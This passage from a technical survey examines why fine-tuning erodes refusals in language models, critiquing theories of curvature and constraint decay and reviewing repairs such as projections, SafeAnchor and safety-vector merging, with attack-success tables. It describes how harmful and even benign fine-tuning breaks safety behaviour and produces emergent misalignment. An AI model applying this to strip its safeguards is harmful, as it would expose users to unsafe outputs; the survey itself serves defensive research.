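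The effect also depended on when the subspace was removed. Removing it during generation, from a model that had already learned the bad behaviour, eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

Removing the subspace from the activations stops any signal along it from reaching later layers, whichever weights produced it, so training can't reduce the loss by using those directions. Projecting the gradient only stops the trained matrices from changing how they write to the subspace. Their original weights still write to it, by an amount that depends on their input. Suppose the row of W that writes to the persona direction is (1, 5) and stays frozen. An input of (1, 0) gives 1, but if other changes shift the input to (0.98, 0.2), the same row gives 1.98, almost double.

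Measurements on finished models support this explanation. In three published models with emergent misalignment, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, so filtering it out removes almost none of that change. In another test, Nadaf took a trained model and projected the subspace out of the matrices that write to it. About 97% of the persona signal measured in the edited model's activations still lay inside that subspace.

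The activation and gradient runs in the main experiment aren't perfectly comparable, because the activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix per layer and the gradient runs trained only two, though each had its own baseline. Nadaf also tested a different weight constraint, which blocked directions taken from the weight changes of misaligned models instead of from activations. This reduced a measure of the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Weight constraints may therefore need directions taken from weight changes, though even then the benefit was small.

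The successful projection had a serious drawback, because the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour in its training data. That behaviour was bad advice, and the same judge scored both outcomes, so the result doesn't show whether a model could still learn a useful task that uses the same directions.

The experiment used one model and didn't measure refusals. Its gradient filter restricted the matrices' outputs, as SaLoRA does, whereas GuardSpace and CWAC restrict which inputs an update can affect. The failure is therefore more directly relevant to SaLoRA. GuardSpace avoids part of the problem by projecting every matrix it trains, which keeps the matrices' inputs from shifting on prompts its projector covers well.

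## Why a constraint can weaken as training continues

Most of these constraints rely on measurements that a developer makes once, at the aligned weights. As fine-tuning moves the weights away from there, the measurements may become inaccurate, and training may turn towards dangerous directions that it avoided at first. Springer and colleagues developed a theory of how this turn happens and concluded that null-space projections and similar defences protect refusals only temporarily. Their theory describes how an unconstrained model can lose its refusals, but they prove much less about constrained models.

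### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory treats fine-tuning as continuous movement of the weights along −g, where g is the gradient of the task loss. The time t is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Let F be the Fisher information matrix for safe behaviour at the aligned weights, M the subspace of its d sharpest directions, and P the projector onto M. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

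- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The curvature is at least λ in each of the d directions of M, and the curvatures in all other directions add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient starts with almost no component in M, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** The path accelerates into M, so ‖√F·PHg‖ ≥ γ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss.

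The factor √F stretches each direction by the square root of its curvature, so movement counts for more where it does more damage.

### How the path bends

For small t, the displacement is

Δθ(t) = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³).

The first term is movement along the starting gradient. The second term appears because the gradient changes as the weights move, and Hg can have a component in M even if g has none.

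Suppose refusals depend on a weight a but not on a weight b, and the safety loss has a curvature of 100 in a. The task loss is ½(b − 1)² + ½a² + ½ab, and both weights start at zero. At the start, a small change in a has no first-order effect on the task loss, so only b moves. Once b is positive, lowering a reduces the task loss, so training begins to lower a. After a short training time t, a has moved by −¼t² to second order, and the safety loss has risen by ½ × 100 × a², or about 3.1t⁴. Doubling the training time from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore multiplies this increase by 16, from about 0.0003 to 0.005.

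Springer and colleagues prove the general result with two theorems. The first gives the cost of moving into M:

rise in safety loss ≥ ½‖√F·PΔθ‖² − O(‖Δθ‖³).

The second gives the distance that the path must move into M when the condition holds:

‖√F·PΔθ(t)‖ ≥ ½γt² − εt − O(t³).

Substituting the second into the first gives a loss that grows at least as fast as λγ²t⁴, up to a constant factor. The paper offers this bound as an explanation for refusals that seem to fail suddenly.

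### Gaps in the quartic law

Including λ in this formula counts the curvature twice, because γ already contains √F. In the two-weight example, γ is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct 3.1t⁴. Multiplying by λ = 100 would overstate the damage a hundredfold. The paper's appendix derives the bound as γ²t⁴, without λ. The paper's informal summary appears to define γ as the component of Hg in M without weighting it by curvature, and the version with λ would be correct under that definition.

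The error terms are a more serious problem. The first theorem gives the safety loss only up to an error of order ‖Δθ‖³, and ‖Δθ‖ grows in proportion to t. For small t, an error of order t³ is larger than t⁴, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the error in the example could be as large as t³, the bound would be useful only after t = 0.32. The quadratic term in the second theorem must also outgrow the linear one, which happens only after t = 2ε/γ, or later with the larger linear term derived in the appendix. But the expansion holds only near the start of training, so t can't be large either. The paper doesn't show that any t meets all these requirements.

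Fourth-power growth in the KL divergence is still plausible. If the starting direction has no effect on the answers to safety prompts, the log probabilities of those answers first change in proportion to t², and the KL divergence grows with the square of that change. The size of the effect then depends on how the path bends and how the sharp directions turn, and this turning can add to the damage or cancel part of it.

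The proof also assumes that the aligned model gives ideal responses with exactly the right probabilities. An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption, that near the aligned weights the safety loss rises at least as fast as the Fisher formula predicts. But the first theorem was supposed to prove this. A model with imperfect safety training could become safer at first, if the task updates also lowered its safety loss.

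### Projecting every step

The theorems cover only unconstrained training. Springer and colleagues extend the conclusion to projections, citing GuardSpace's null-space projector as a solution that holds only at one point in training. Curvature coupling would defeat a method that constrained only the first update, but GuardSpace keeps its projector in place throughout training.

If a method removes the component in M from every step, the weights follow −(I − P)g, so PΔθ stays at zero however strongly the task loss curves. In the two-weight example, the projection removes the task's downward push on a at every step. Training takes b to 1, and the safety loss never rises, whatever the size of γ.

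This protection fails if M rotates as the weights move. Suppose the safety loss is ½ × 100 × (a + ¼b²)² instead of ½ × 100 × a². At the start, only a matters. By the time b reaches 0.2, the sharp direction has turned by about 0.1 radians towards b, so a projector that blocks only changes in a still allows some movement along that direction. The safety loss is then 0.005, the same as for the unprojected path at t = 0.2, and again grows with the fourth power of the distance. A projector recomputed at every step would avoid this damage by lowering a slightly as b grew.

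The paper doesn't prove that the sharp directions of real models rotate in this way. Its appendix gives an upper limit on the rotation, assuming that F changes smoothly and that the curvatures inside M are clearly larger than those outside. The proof subtracts the effect of rotation from the movement into M, which leaves a coefficient of ½γ − ρ on t², where ρ measures the rotation. Rotation therefore weakens the proof's guarantee of damage. The appendix requires γ > ρ, but the coefficient is positive only if γ > 2ρ.

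Rotation also matters less for some projectors than for others. A null-space projector that covers every trained matrix keeps the responses to its recorded prompts constant however far the weights move, because it relies on the layers' inputs instead of a local estimate of curvature. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reports that with a fixed projector, the ASR on HEx-PHI, the published version of Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions, stayed near its floor from the first epoch to the eighth. This is direct evidence that a fixed constraint does not always weaken quickly, although it comes from an unusually effective projector.

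Gradient-based methods can recompute their subspace during training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this for the reverse problem of protecting general abilities during safety training. It refreshes the protected subspace every K steps, which takes one extra gradient computation for each reference direction. Its guarantee holds only to first order, and some interference can build up between refreshes.

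### Testing the theory on fine-tuned models

The first part of the condition requires a steep fall in curvature. Springer and colleagues found one in every type of weight matrix, with a similar pattern from layer to layer. They also proved that if the error signals on safety prompts occupy r of a layer's d output dimensions, the layer's Fisher matrix has a rank of at most r × d. For d = 4,096 and r = 10, this allows up to about 41,000 sharp directions out of 16.8 million, or about 0.2%.

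They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to AdvBench prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA / all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA / all weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 / 1.77 | 2.07 / 2.15 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 / 1.76 | 2.68 / 2.92 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 1.10 / 1.38 | 3.63 / 3.42 |
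| 100 Alpaca examples resembling harmful data | 1.18 / 3.70 | 3.15 / 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 / 3.82 | 3.94 / 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 / 3.65 | 3.92 / 3.86 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.89 / 4.51 | 4.55 / 3.98 |

The paper concludes that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LoRA training on summaries or mathematics left Llama's score where it was.

When the team trained all the weights, the overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones, but it seems to track the type of data more closely than how harmful the model became. Training on mathematics, a benign dataset, left Qwen with a harmfulness of 3.42, not far below the 3.78–3.98 of the harmful and bad-advice datasets, yet the paper reports substantially lower overlap for the benign datasets.

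The score failed to track harmfulness under LoRA. The team suggests that LoRA's restricted updates may strengthen curvature coupling, which the score doesn't measure.

The experiments don't test whether the path bends, because the overlap score uses only the final displacement, and a high score could come from a gradient that pointed into M from the first step. They also don't measure the initial orthogonality, the growth of the safety loss over time, or γ, so the t⁴ law remains untested. The paper recommends that developers estimate γ before training, but says the necessary curvature calculation takes a prohibitive amount of compute.

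### Refusals lost after 100 benign examples

Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads to a refusal.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Each version was fine-tuned in three ways, on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI in percent, first for 100 examples and then for 5,000.

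| Model | Before | All weights | LoRA | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 / 71.2 | 2.4 / 44.8 | 63.3 / 68.5 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 / 74.8 | 24.5 / 58.8 | 77.6 / 67.3 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 / 67.6 | 11.0 / 31.2 | 42.1 / 49.4 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 / 57.9 | 4.5 / 9.1 | 32.7 / 60.3 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 / 69.4 | 0.1 / 21.2 | 18.7 / 52.1 |
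| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 / 57.6 | 2.5 / 16.7 | 24.5 / 34.2 |

Extra safety training gave little protection when the team updated all the weights. Results on Dolly were similar. A version of Llama aligned by direct preference optimization went from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and 67.9% after 5,000. Most of the damage therefore happened within the first 100 examples, or 25 steps. This doesn't contradict the quartic law, which covers only the start of training, but it leaves a very short period in which the law could apply.

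The training also did unusually heavy damage to general ability. The released Llama's score on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Qwen's fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7% and then 50.6%. The paper calls the early loss mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. A lower learning rate would probably do less damage to refusals as well. In the experiments by Springer and colleagues, one pass through 100 random Alpaca examples raised the smaller Llama's harmfulness only from 1.11 to 1.76.

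### Curvature before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Safety training reduced sharpness by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples lowered sharpness further in the middle layers, but made the last layer's final feed-forward matrix 11.2 times as sharp. The same matrix became only about 1.2 times as sharp in a comparison that used science questions and a model trained to answer them. The team concludes that benign fine-tuning makes the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it fragile.

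Some of these changes may reflect how likely the model is to refuse rather than how sensitive it is. The team used the empirical Fisher, which shrinks when a model gives its target answers with high confidence. The prompts also came from the safety training set, so the aligned model had been trained on these same refusals. In the earlier one-weight example, raising the refusal probability from 90% to 99% makes the empirical Fisher value 100 times smaller, while the true Fisher value falls by a factor of nine. A drop from 99% to 96.7% then makes the empirical value 11 times larger.

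A change in confidence alone should affect all the layers in the same direction, so it can't explain why the last layer sharpened while the middle layers flattened. The location of the change is therefore better evidence than its size. But the team measured the sharpness after the refusals had failed, so we can't conclude from the measurement that sharpness caused the failure.

The team also examined the activations just before the first word of the answer. In the damaged model, the preference for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the preference for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activation into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the difference between the two preferences. That result is almost guaranteed, because a model computes its next word directly from the final layer's output, so copying that output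 transfers the aligned model's choice no matter which layers were damaged.

The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, and it suggests that the damage is towards the end of the network. However, Lee and colleagues restored most refusals in a Llama-3.1-8B model by replacing activations at layer 15 of 32. Their model had been fine-tuned on harmful examples, and they replaced activations throughout the answer, so benign and harmful fine-tuning may damage different layers.

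### Examples that seem safe at the start

If refusals fail because some training examples push directly against safety, removing those examples should help. Guo and colleagues used two published ranking methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. One method ranks examples by how closely their gradients match those of harmful data.

Training Llama on the low-conflict examples still gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 53–55% with one ranking and 62–71% with the other, compared with 63–83% for random examples. In the model with the most safety training, the second ranking gave a higher ASR than random selection (70.6% against 63.4%). Avoiding conflict reduced the damage in most cases, but attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

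The theory of bending paths would predict this result, since a gradient can start in a harmless direction and turn later. But the result isn't a clean test of the theory, because a gradient that looks unlike harmful training as a whole can still have a component in a few sharp directions, and a low rank doesn't mean zero conflict. The result is a reason for caution about choosing data only once, before training. It is less relevant to SafeGrad, which checks for conflict at every step.

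### LoRA and sharpness-aware training

At each step, sharpness-aware training moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies this gradient to the original weights. To first order, that gradient is

g + ρHg/‖g‖.

The extra term pushes against the bend in the path. By time t, it has contributed −ρtHg/‖g‖ to the displacement, while the bend has contributed ½t²Hg. In the two-weight example with ρ = 0.05, the push more than cancels the bend very early, when the movement is tiny, and at t = 0.2 it cuts the movement of the weight a roughly in half. Because the push grows with t and the bend with t², this protection should weaken as training continues.

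Guo and colleagues used an adaptive version, ASAM, which scales the trial move to the size of each weight. It helped at 100 examples, much more in Qwen than in Llama. At 5,000 examples, it made almost no difference to the released Llama and left the released Qwen slightly less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. But in the Llama model with the most safety training, it lowered the ASR by about 18 percentage points at both dataset sizes, so its protection didn't always fade. ASAM flattens the loss on the task data, which doesn't necessarily flatten the safety loss.

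LoRA protected refusals far better than ASAM at both sizes and preserved general ability. After 5,000 examples, the released Llama scored 65.3% on MMLU with LoRA, compared with 28.0% when the team trained all the weights, but the LoRA model still complied with 44.8% of harmful prompts. The team attributes the early success of LoRA and ASAM to lower sharpness near the output, but reports no curvature measurements for models trained with either. LoRA may simply have changed the weights less, because one of its two matrices starts at zero and 100 examples allowed only about 20 steps. The paper doesn't report how well each model learned to follow Alpaca's instructions, so readers can't distinguish protection from slow learning.

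### How easily refusals return

After the 100-example run, further training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. After the 5,000-example run, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model never lost its knowledge of which requests are harmful. A model that refused everything would also have an ASR of 0%, and the paper doesn't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. Most general scores stayed about the same, but accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell by 11 points for one repaired Llama model and 13 for one repaired Qwen model.

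Forcing answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the ASR without any training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama trained on 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on 10,000. A refusal is the natural continuation of an apology in any text, so the drop alone is weak evidence that safety knowledge survived. The difference between the two models is stronger evidence, because it suggests that something from the longer safety training remained.

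A company that offers fine-tuning could run a repair like this after each customer's job. The experiments cover only damage from harmless data, so they don't show that ten examples would undo a deliberate attack.

### Whether alignment is sharp or flat

Springer and colleagues place safety in sharp directions, while Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the safety loss flatter. These claims are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Springer and colleagues compare directions within one aligned model and find a few that are much sharper than the rest. Guo and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training and find that its sharpest directions have become less sharp. For example, if safety training reduced the curvatures of two directions from 1,000 and 1 to 10 and 0.01, both would be flatter than before, but the first would still be 1,000 times sharper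 than the second.

The flattening is still hard to reconcile with the quartic law, under which the damage depends on the curvature at the aligned weights. If that curvature really fell by a factor of 100, the same displacement should do a hundredth of the damage. Yet fine-tuning on 100 benign examples damaged the extra-aligned models about as badly as the released ones. Part of the flattening may be an artefact of the empirical Fisher. Fine-tuning may also move the weights so far that the starting curvature no longer predicts the damage well. In the one-weight example, even the true Fisher value becomes 25 times larger as the probability of refusal falls from 99% to 50%.

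The two accounts also differ on the cause. Springer and colleagues argue that the curvature of the task loss steers the weights into directions that were already sharp, whereas Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes the last layer sharp. Measuring both kinds of curvature at several points during a single run could distinguish these explanations, but each team measured only the start and the end.

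*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, regardless of the fine-tuning method. It concludes that safety behaviours move to less influential parts of weight space instead of disappearing. These findings are consistent with the quick recovery of refusals and give some reason to doubt that the sharp directions rotate very far.

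### Erosion over successive fine-tunes

Developers often fine-tune the same model several times, and small errors in a constraint can add up with each round. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train each of three models in four stages, in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench in percent, averaged over the four stages.

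| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Fifth with moderate gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

O-LoRA learns each task in directions perpendicular to the updates from earlier tasks. The last method, which the team proposes, keeps the examples whose gradient size is closest to the median. Randomly selecting the same number of examples did much worse, so the benefit doesn't come only from shorter training. In a separate test on Dolly, the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage, raising Qwen2.5's ASR from 2.1% to 18.4%, while those with moderate gradients raised it to 5.8%. Many of the high-gradient examples have short answers, which differ sharply from the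 longer ones an aligned model tends to give.

The researchers conclude that gradient size is only part of the problem, because clipping large gradients lowered Qwen2.5's ASR only to 31.2%. Their optimizer, AdamW, already rescales its steps, so clipping may have had little effect on how far the weights moved.

The ASR of the ordinary Llama model had a standard deviation of 22.5 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mostly to differences between stages. Safety therefore varied widely over the sequence, but we can't tell from the averages whether it declined steadily from one task to the next.

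### SafeAnchor

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, designed a constraint for this setting that follows the safety subspace as it moves. (This Guo is not the one who led *When Safety Routing Breaks*.) The method works as follows:

1. Compute an empirical Fisher matrix for each LoRA layer from 500 safety examples. Keep the directions that account for 90% of the curvature, which is about eight per layer.
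2. Train on the new task, and remove most of each task gradient's component along those directions. The removal is stricter in layers with more total curvature.
3. Add a KL penalty that keeps the outputs on the safety examples close to those of the model from the previous stage.
4. After each task, test the model on 200 harmful prompts. If its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, train for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task data.
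5. Recompute the safety directions at the new weights, combine them with the old ones, and use SVD to keep the most important.

In the main test, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on medicine, law and programming in turn, and an extension added finance and science. The safety score averages the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a measure of freedom from social bias, so it isn't comparable with an attack success rate.

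| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeGrad recomputes its safety gradient during training, yet it still lost about seven safety points per task, while SafeAnchor lost about two. After the first three tasks, SafeAnchor's average task score was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. Its final safety score was between 83.9 and 85.2 in all six orders of those tasks. Results were similar on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where safety ended at 82.6 with SafeAnchor and 39.2 without any protection.

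Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. The paper sets the threshold for extra safety training at 86.8, using the same starting score of 91.4, and reports that every model below the threshold recovered to well above it. The average after the third task should therefore be above 86.8, but the table gives 85.2. The discrepancy may come from confusing the refusal rate with the combined score. Relaxing the projection also raised safety from 79.6 to 82.4, even though it lets more of the task gradient into the protected directions. The general pattern may replicate, but differences of a few points should be read with caution.

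In SafeAnchor, Guo, Wu and Yiu also measured rotation directly by comparing the safety directions in the query matrices, which are part of the attention layers, before and after each task. The average cosine was 0.91 after medicine, 0.89 between medicine and law, 0.87 between law and code, and 0.82 from start to finish. Random subspaces would give about 0.006, so the paper describes the subspace as stable.

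A cosine of 0.82 is less reassuring for a projector. It means the direction has turned by about 35 degrees, which puts a third of its squared length outside the original subspace. A fixed projector would leave that third open to change. Even after one task, the exposed share would be about 17%.

Some of this rotation may come from LoRA itself. The method finds sharp directions among the entries of the two thin matrices, B and A. When B is zero, as it normally is at the start, changing A has no effect on the model, so the first safety subspace can't contain any direction that involves A. Once B has grown, changing A does affect the model, and the measured subspace must rotate to include directions that involve A, even if the sharp directions of the full weight matrix don't change.

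Keeping the initial subspace fixed despite the rotation lowered safety after three tasks only modestly, from 85.2 to 80.1, still far above the 43.6 of ordinary LoRA. That run still had the KL penalty and the extra safety training, which may have repaired some of the damage the outdated projector let through. Updating the subspace can also weaken protection. The method keeps only about eight directions per layer, so SVD can discard old directions as new ones come in, and the projector then stops protecting any safe behaviour that still depends on the old ones.

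## Merging models to keep or restore safety

Most of the methods so far act while the model is training. A developer can also fine-tune without constraints and repair the model afterwards through model merging, which means adding, subtracting or averaging the weights of existing models. Merging requires no further training of the fine-tuned model, so the developer can make many versions and test each one.

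### Task vectors and averages

A task vector τ is the displacement that fine-tuning on one task produces, treated as something that a developer can add to other models. Merging several fine-tuned versions of the same model gives the weights

θ_merged = θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

where θ is the shared starting point and each coefficient λ sets how much of a task vector to include. With two task vectors and both coefficients at ½, the merge is the plain average of the two fine-tuned models. Two popular variants change the task vectors before adding them. TIES drops the smallest changes and settles conflicts between positive and negative ones, while DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

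Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a useless one. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs whatever number it receives. It has two hidden units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The first unit has an input weight and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 for both. A second network with the two units swapped does the same thing. But averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network always outputs zero.

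Networks trained separately from random starting weights have this problem on a large scale, because nothing makes their hidden units line up. Song and Zheng's (2026) survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explains that fine-tuning from the same pretrained model avoids it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so each hidden unit keeps the role it learned in pretraining.

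The survey measures whether two models can be mixed by the loss barrier between them:

barrier = the highest loss on the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂ − the larger of the losses at θ₁ and θ₂.

If the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity. The survey also gives a bound for the average of two models:

loss(average) ≤ mean of the two losses + (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where L is the highest curvature in any direction. Models with a common ancestor are close together, which keeps the last term small. But L can be very large if even one direction is sharp, so the bound is often too loose to be useful. Each barrier also applies to only one loss. A line with no barrier for ordinary text can still pass through weights at which the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

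### Keeping part of the displacement

The simplest repair is to move the fine-tuned model part of the way back to the aligned one, keeping a fraction λ of the displacement. Suppose that both losses are quadratic, that the safety loss is lowest at the aligned weights, and that the task loss is lowest at the fine-tuned weights. The rise in safety loss at θ + λΔθ is then

½(λΔθ)ᵀH(λΔθ) = λ² × the rise at full displacement,

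where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss. The distance left to the best weights for the task is 1 − λ of the original distance, so (1 − λ)² of the task improvement is missing.

| Displacement kept | Safety damage left | Task improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 70% | 49% | 91% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% |

The trade is favourable because the task loss is flat near the fine-tuned weights, where the safety loss is steepest. The percentages hold for any H, so the developer doesn't have to know which directions are sharp. But the percentages do depend on the other assumptions. For example, if fine-tuning stopped halfway to the best weights for the task, keeping 70% of the displacement would keep only 77% of the improvement.

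If the safety basin has a step-like edge, the share of the displacement a developer can keep without losing refusals depends on where that edge lies. Suppose the model refuses every harmful prompt up to 60% of the displacement and none beyond it. Keeping 70% then restores no refusals, while keeping 59% restores all of them and gives 83% of the task improvement. If the edge lies at 20%, the developer has to give up about two thirds of the improvement. The developer can find the edge by repeatedly testing a merged model at the midpoint of the remaining interval. If there is only one edge, seven tests locate it to within 1% of the displacement.

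### Mixing an instruction-tuned model with its base

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed instruction-tuned models with their base models to reverse the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. In Gemma-3-12B, the mixture with 40% instruction-tuned weights scored 44.3% on a hard knowledge test, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. It was also much less overconfident than the instruction-tuned model.

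The team also measured safety with ToxiGen, a toxic-language test where higher scores mean safer. The last column gives Gemma's score for following precise instructions when the two models are mixed by spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc between them instead of a straight line.

| Instruction-tuned share | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
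| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 | 77.1 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 | 76.2 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 | 47.5 |
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 19.4 |

The quadratic rule predicts that moving a model's weights a tenth of the way towards the base model will remove 1% of the safety gained in instruction tuning. Gemma lost 65% of that gain and Qwen lost all of it. Gemma's instruction following hardly changed, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the loss of safety.

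Safety appears to change abruptly very close to the instruction-tuned weights, but the test, ToxiGen, may exaggerate the change. Gemma scored between 43.2 and 43.3 at all six shares from 0% to 50%. Six different models are unlikely to be equally safe, so each may have given the same answer to every question. ToxiGen also doesn't measure refusals. Hu and colleagues argue that merging poses no new risk because no mixture is less safe than the public base model, but most of the Qwen mixtures scored about two points below it.

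### Adding a safety vector

Moving back along the displacement gives up some of the task improvement. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to undo only the damage to safety, with a method called RESTA. They obtained a safety vector by subtracting an unsafe version of a model from the aligned one, and added it to the fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γ(θ_aligned − θ_unsafe),

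where γ sets the strength. They also used DARE to thin out the task vector. On harmful questions, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2 fell from 33.6% to 12.2% after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes LoRA, and from 22.2% to 4.3% after training all the weights.

Adding the safety vector works only if the customer's fine-tuning and the harmful fine-tuning damaged refusals in the same direction. For example, if refusals depend on one weight, which the customer's training raised by 0.3 and the harmful training by 1, adding 0.3 times the safety vector repairs the damage completely. Adding 0.6 times the vector overshoots by 0.3, which on a quadratic loss leaves the model as damaged as before. If the harmful training broke refusals through a different weight, the safety vector repairs nothing and may do new damage.

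#### EnchTable

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, adjusted both the direction and the length of the safety vector. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on harmful data, using a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights. Subtract the result from the aligned model to get the safety vector Δ.
2. Compute the task vector Δ_task by subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones.
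3. Scale Δ by α = β‖Δ_task‖/‖Δ‖. With the default β = 0.1, the safety vector becomes a tenth as long as the task vector.
4. In each layer i, compute an interference score sᵢ and add αe^(−sᵢ)Δᵢ to the fine-tuned weights.

The score is zero if the main directions of the two vectors are perpendicular in that layer, and it rises as they overlap. For example, if each vector has a single piece of strength 2, and the cosine is 0.5 both between their input directions and between their output directions, the score is 1 and the layer receives 37% of the scaled safety vector. Doubling the strength of both pieces at the same angles doubles the score, so the method also reduces the safety vector more in layers where the vectors are large.

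The team repaired three publicly available models built on Llama-3-8B. Each cell gives the share of unsafe answers, then the task score, both in percent. The safety averages for medicine are calculated from the paper's results on four individual test sets, because some of its printed averages don't match those results.

| Method | Code | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.2 / 67.4 | 47.1 / 59.7 | 10.9 / 73.7 |
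| Safe LoRA | 4.8 / 53.7 | 57.6 / 3.0 | 5.4 / 56.9 |
| RESTA | 2.0 / 61.6 | 4.2 / 44.3 | 23.5 / 61.7 |
| EnchTable, feed-forward layers | 1.9 / 64.4 | 0.6 / 59.6 | 0.2 / 73.8 |

EnchTable made all three models safer than Meta's own aligned version, whose answers were unsafe 3.0% of the time, and only the programming model lost much of its task score. It changed only the feed-forward matrices in the middle eight of 32 layers. RESTA made the medical model less safe, which is consistent with a safety vector that overshoots or points in the wrong direction. Safe LoRA did better than EnchTable on a model that the team had fine-tuned with LoRA. It left 2.7% of answers unsafe, compared with 5.1% for EnchTable, with almost the same task score.

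The ablation suggests that the scaling helps by making the safety vector longer, although Wu and colleagues present it as a way to stop the vector from interfering with the task. Adding the unscaled vector left both programming scores unchanged and didn't reduce unsafe answers, probably because the vector was too short to have an effect. With scaling but without the linear approximation, 63.7% of answers were still unsafe. RESTA doesn't use the approximation either, and it reduced unsafe answers to 2.0% on the same model, so an ordinary safety vector can work, perhaps at a different strength.

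The strength β also had to fall within a narrow range. The programming model was safer than Meta's version only when β was between 0.1 and 0.14, and unsafe answers increased again above about 0.12, as the overshooting example predicts. The team measured only unsafe answers and task scores, so the results don't show whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests.

#### LSSF

A safety vector from harmful fine-tuning also contains changes unrelated to refusals. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, filter these out by keeping only the part of the vector that writes to directions the aligned model uses when it refuses. They run 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the aligned model, standardise each layer's outputs, and find their main directions by SVD. The repaired weights are

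θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + αPδ,

where δ is the safety vector and P keeps the leading r output directions in each layer.

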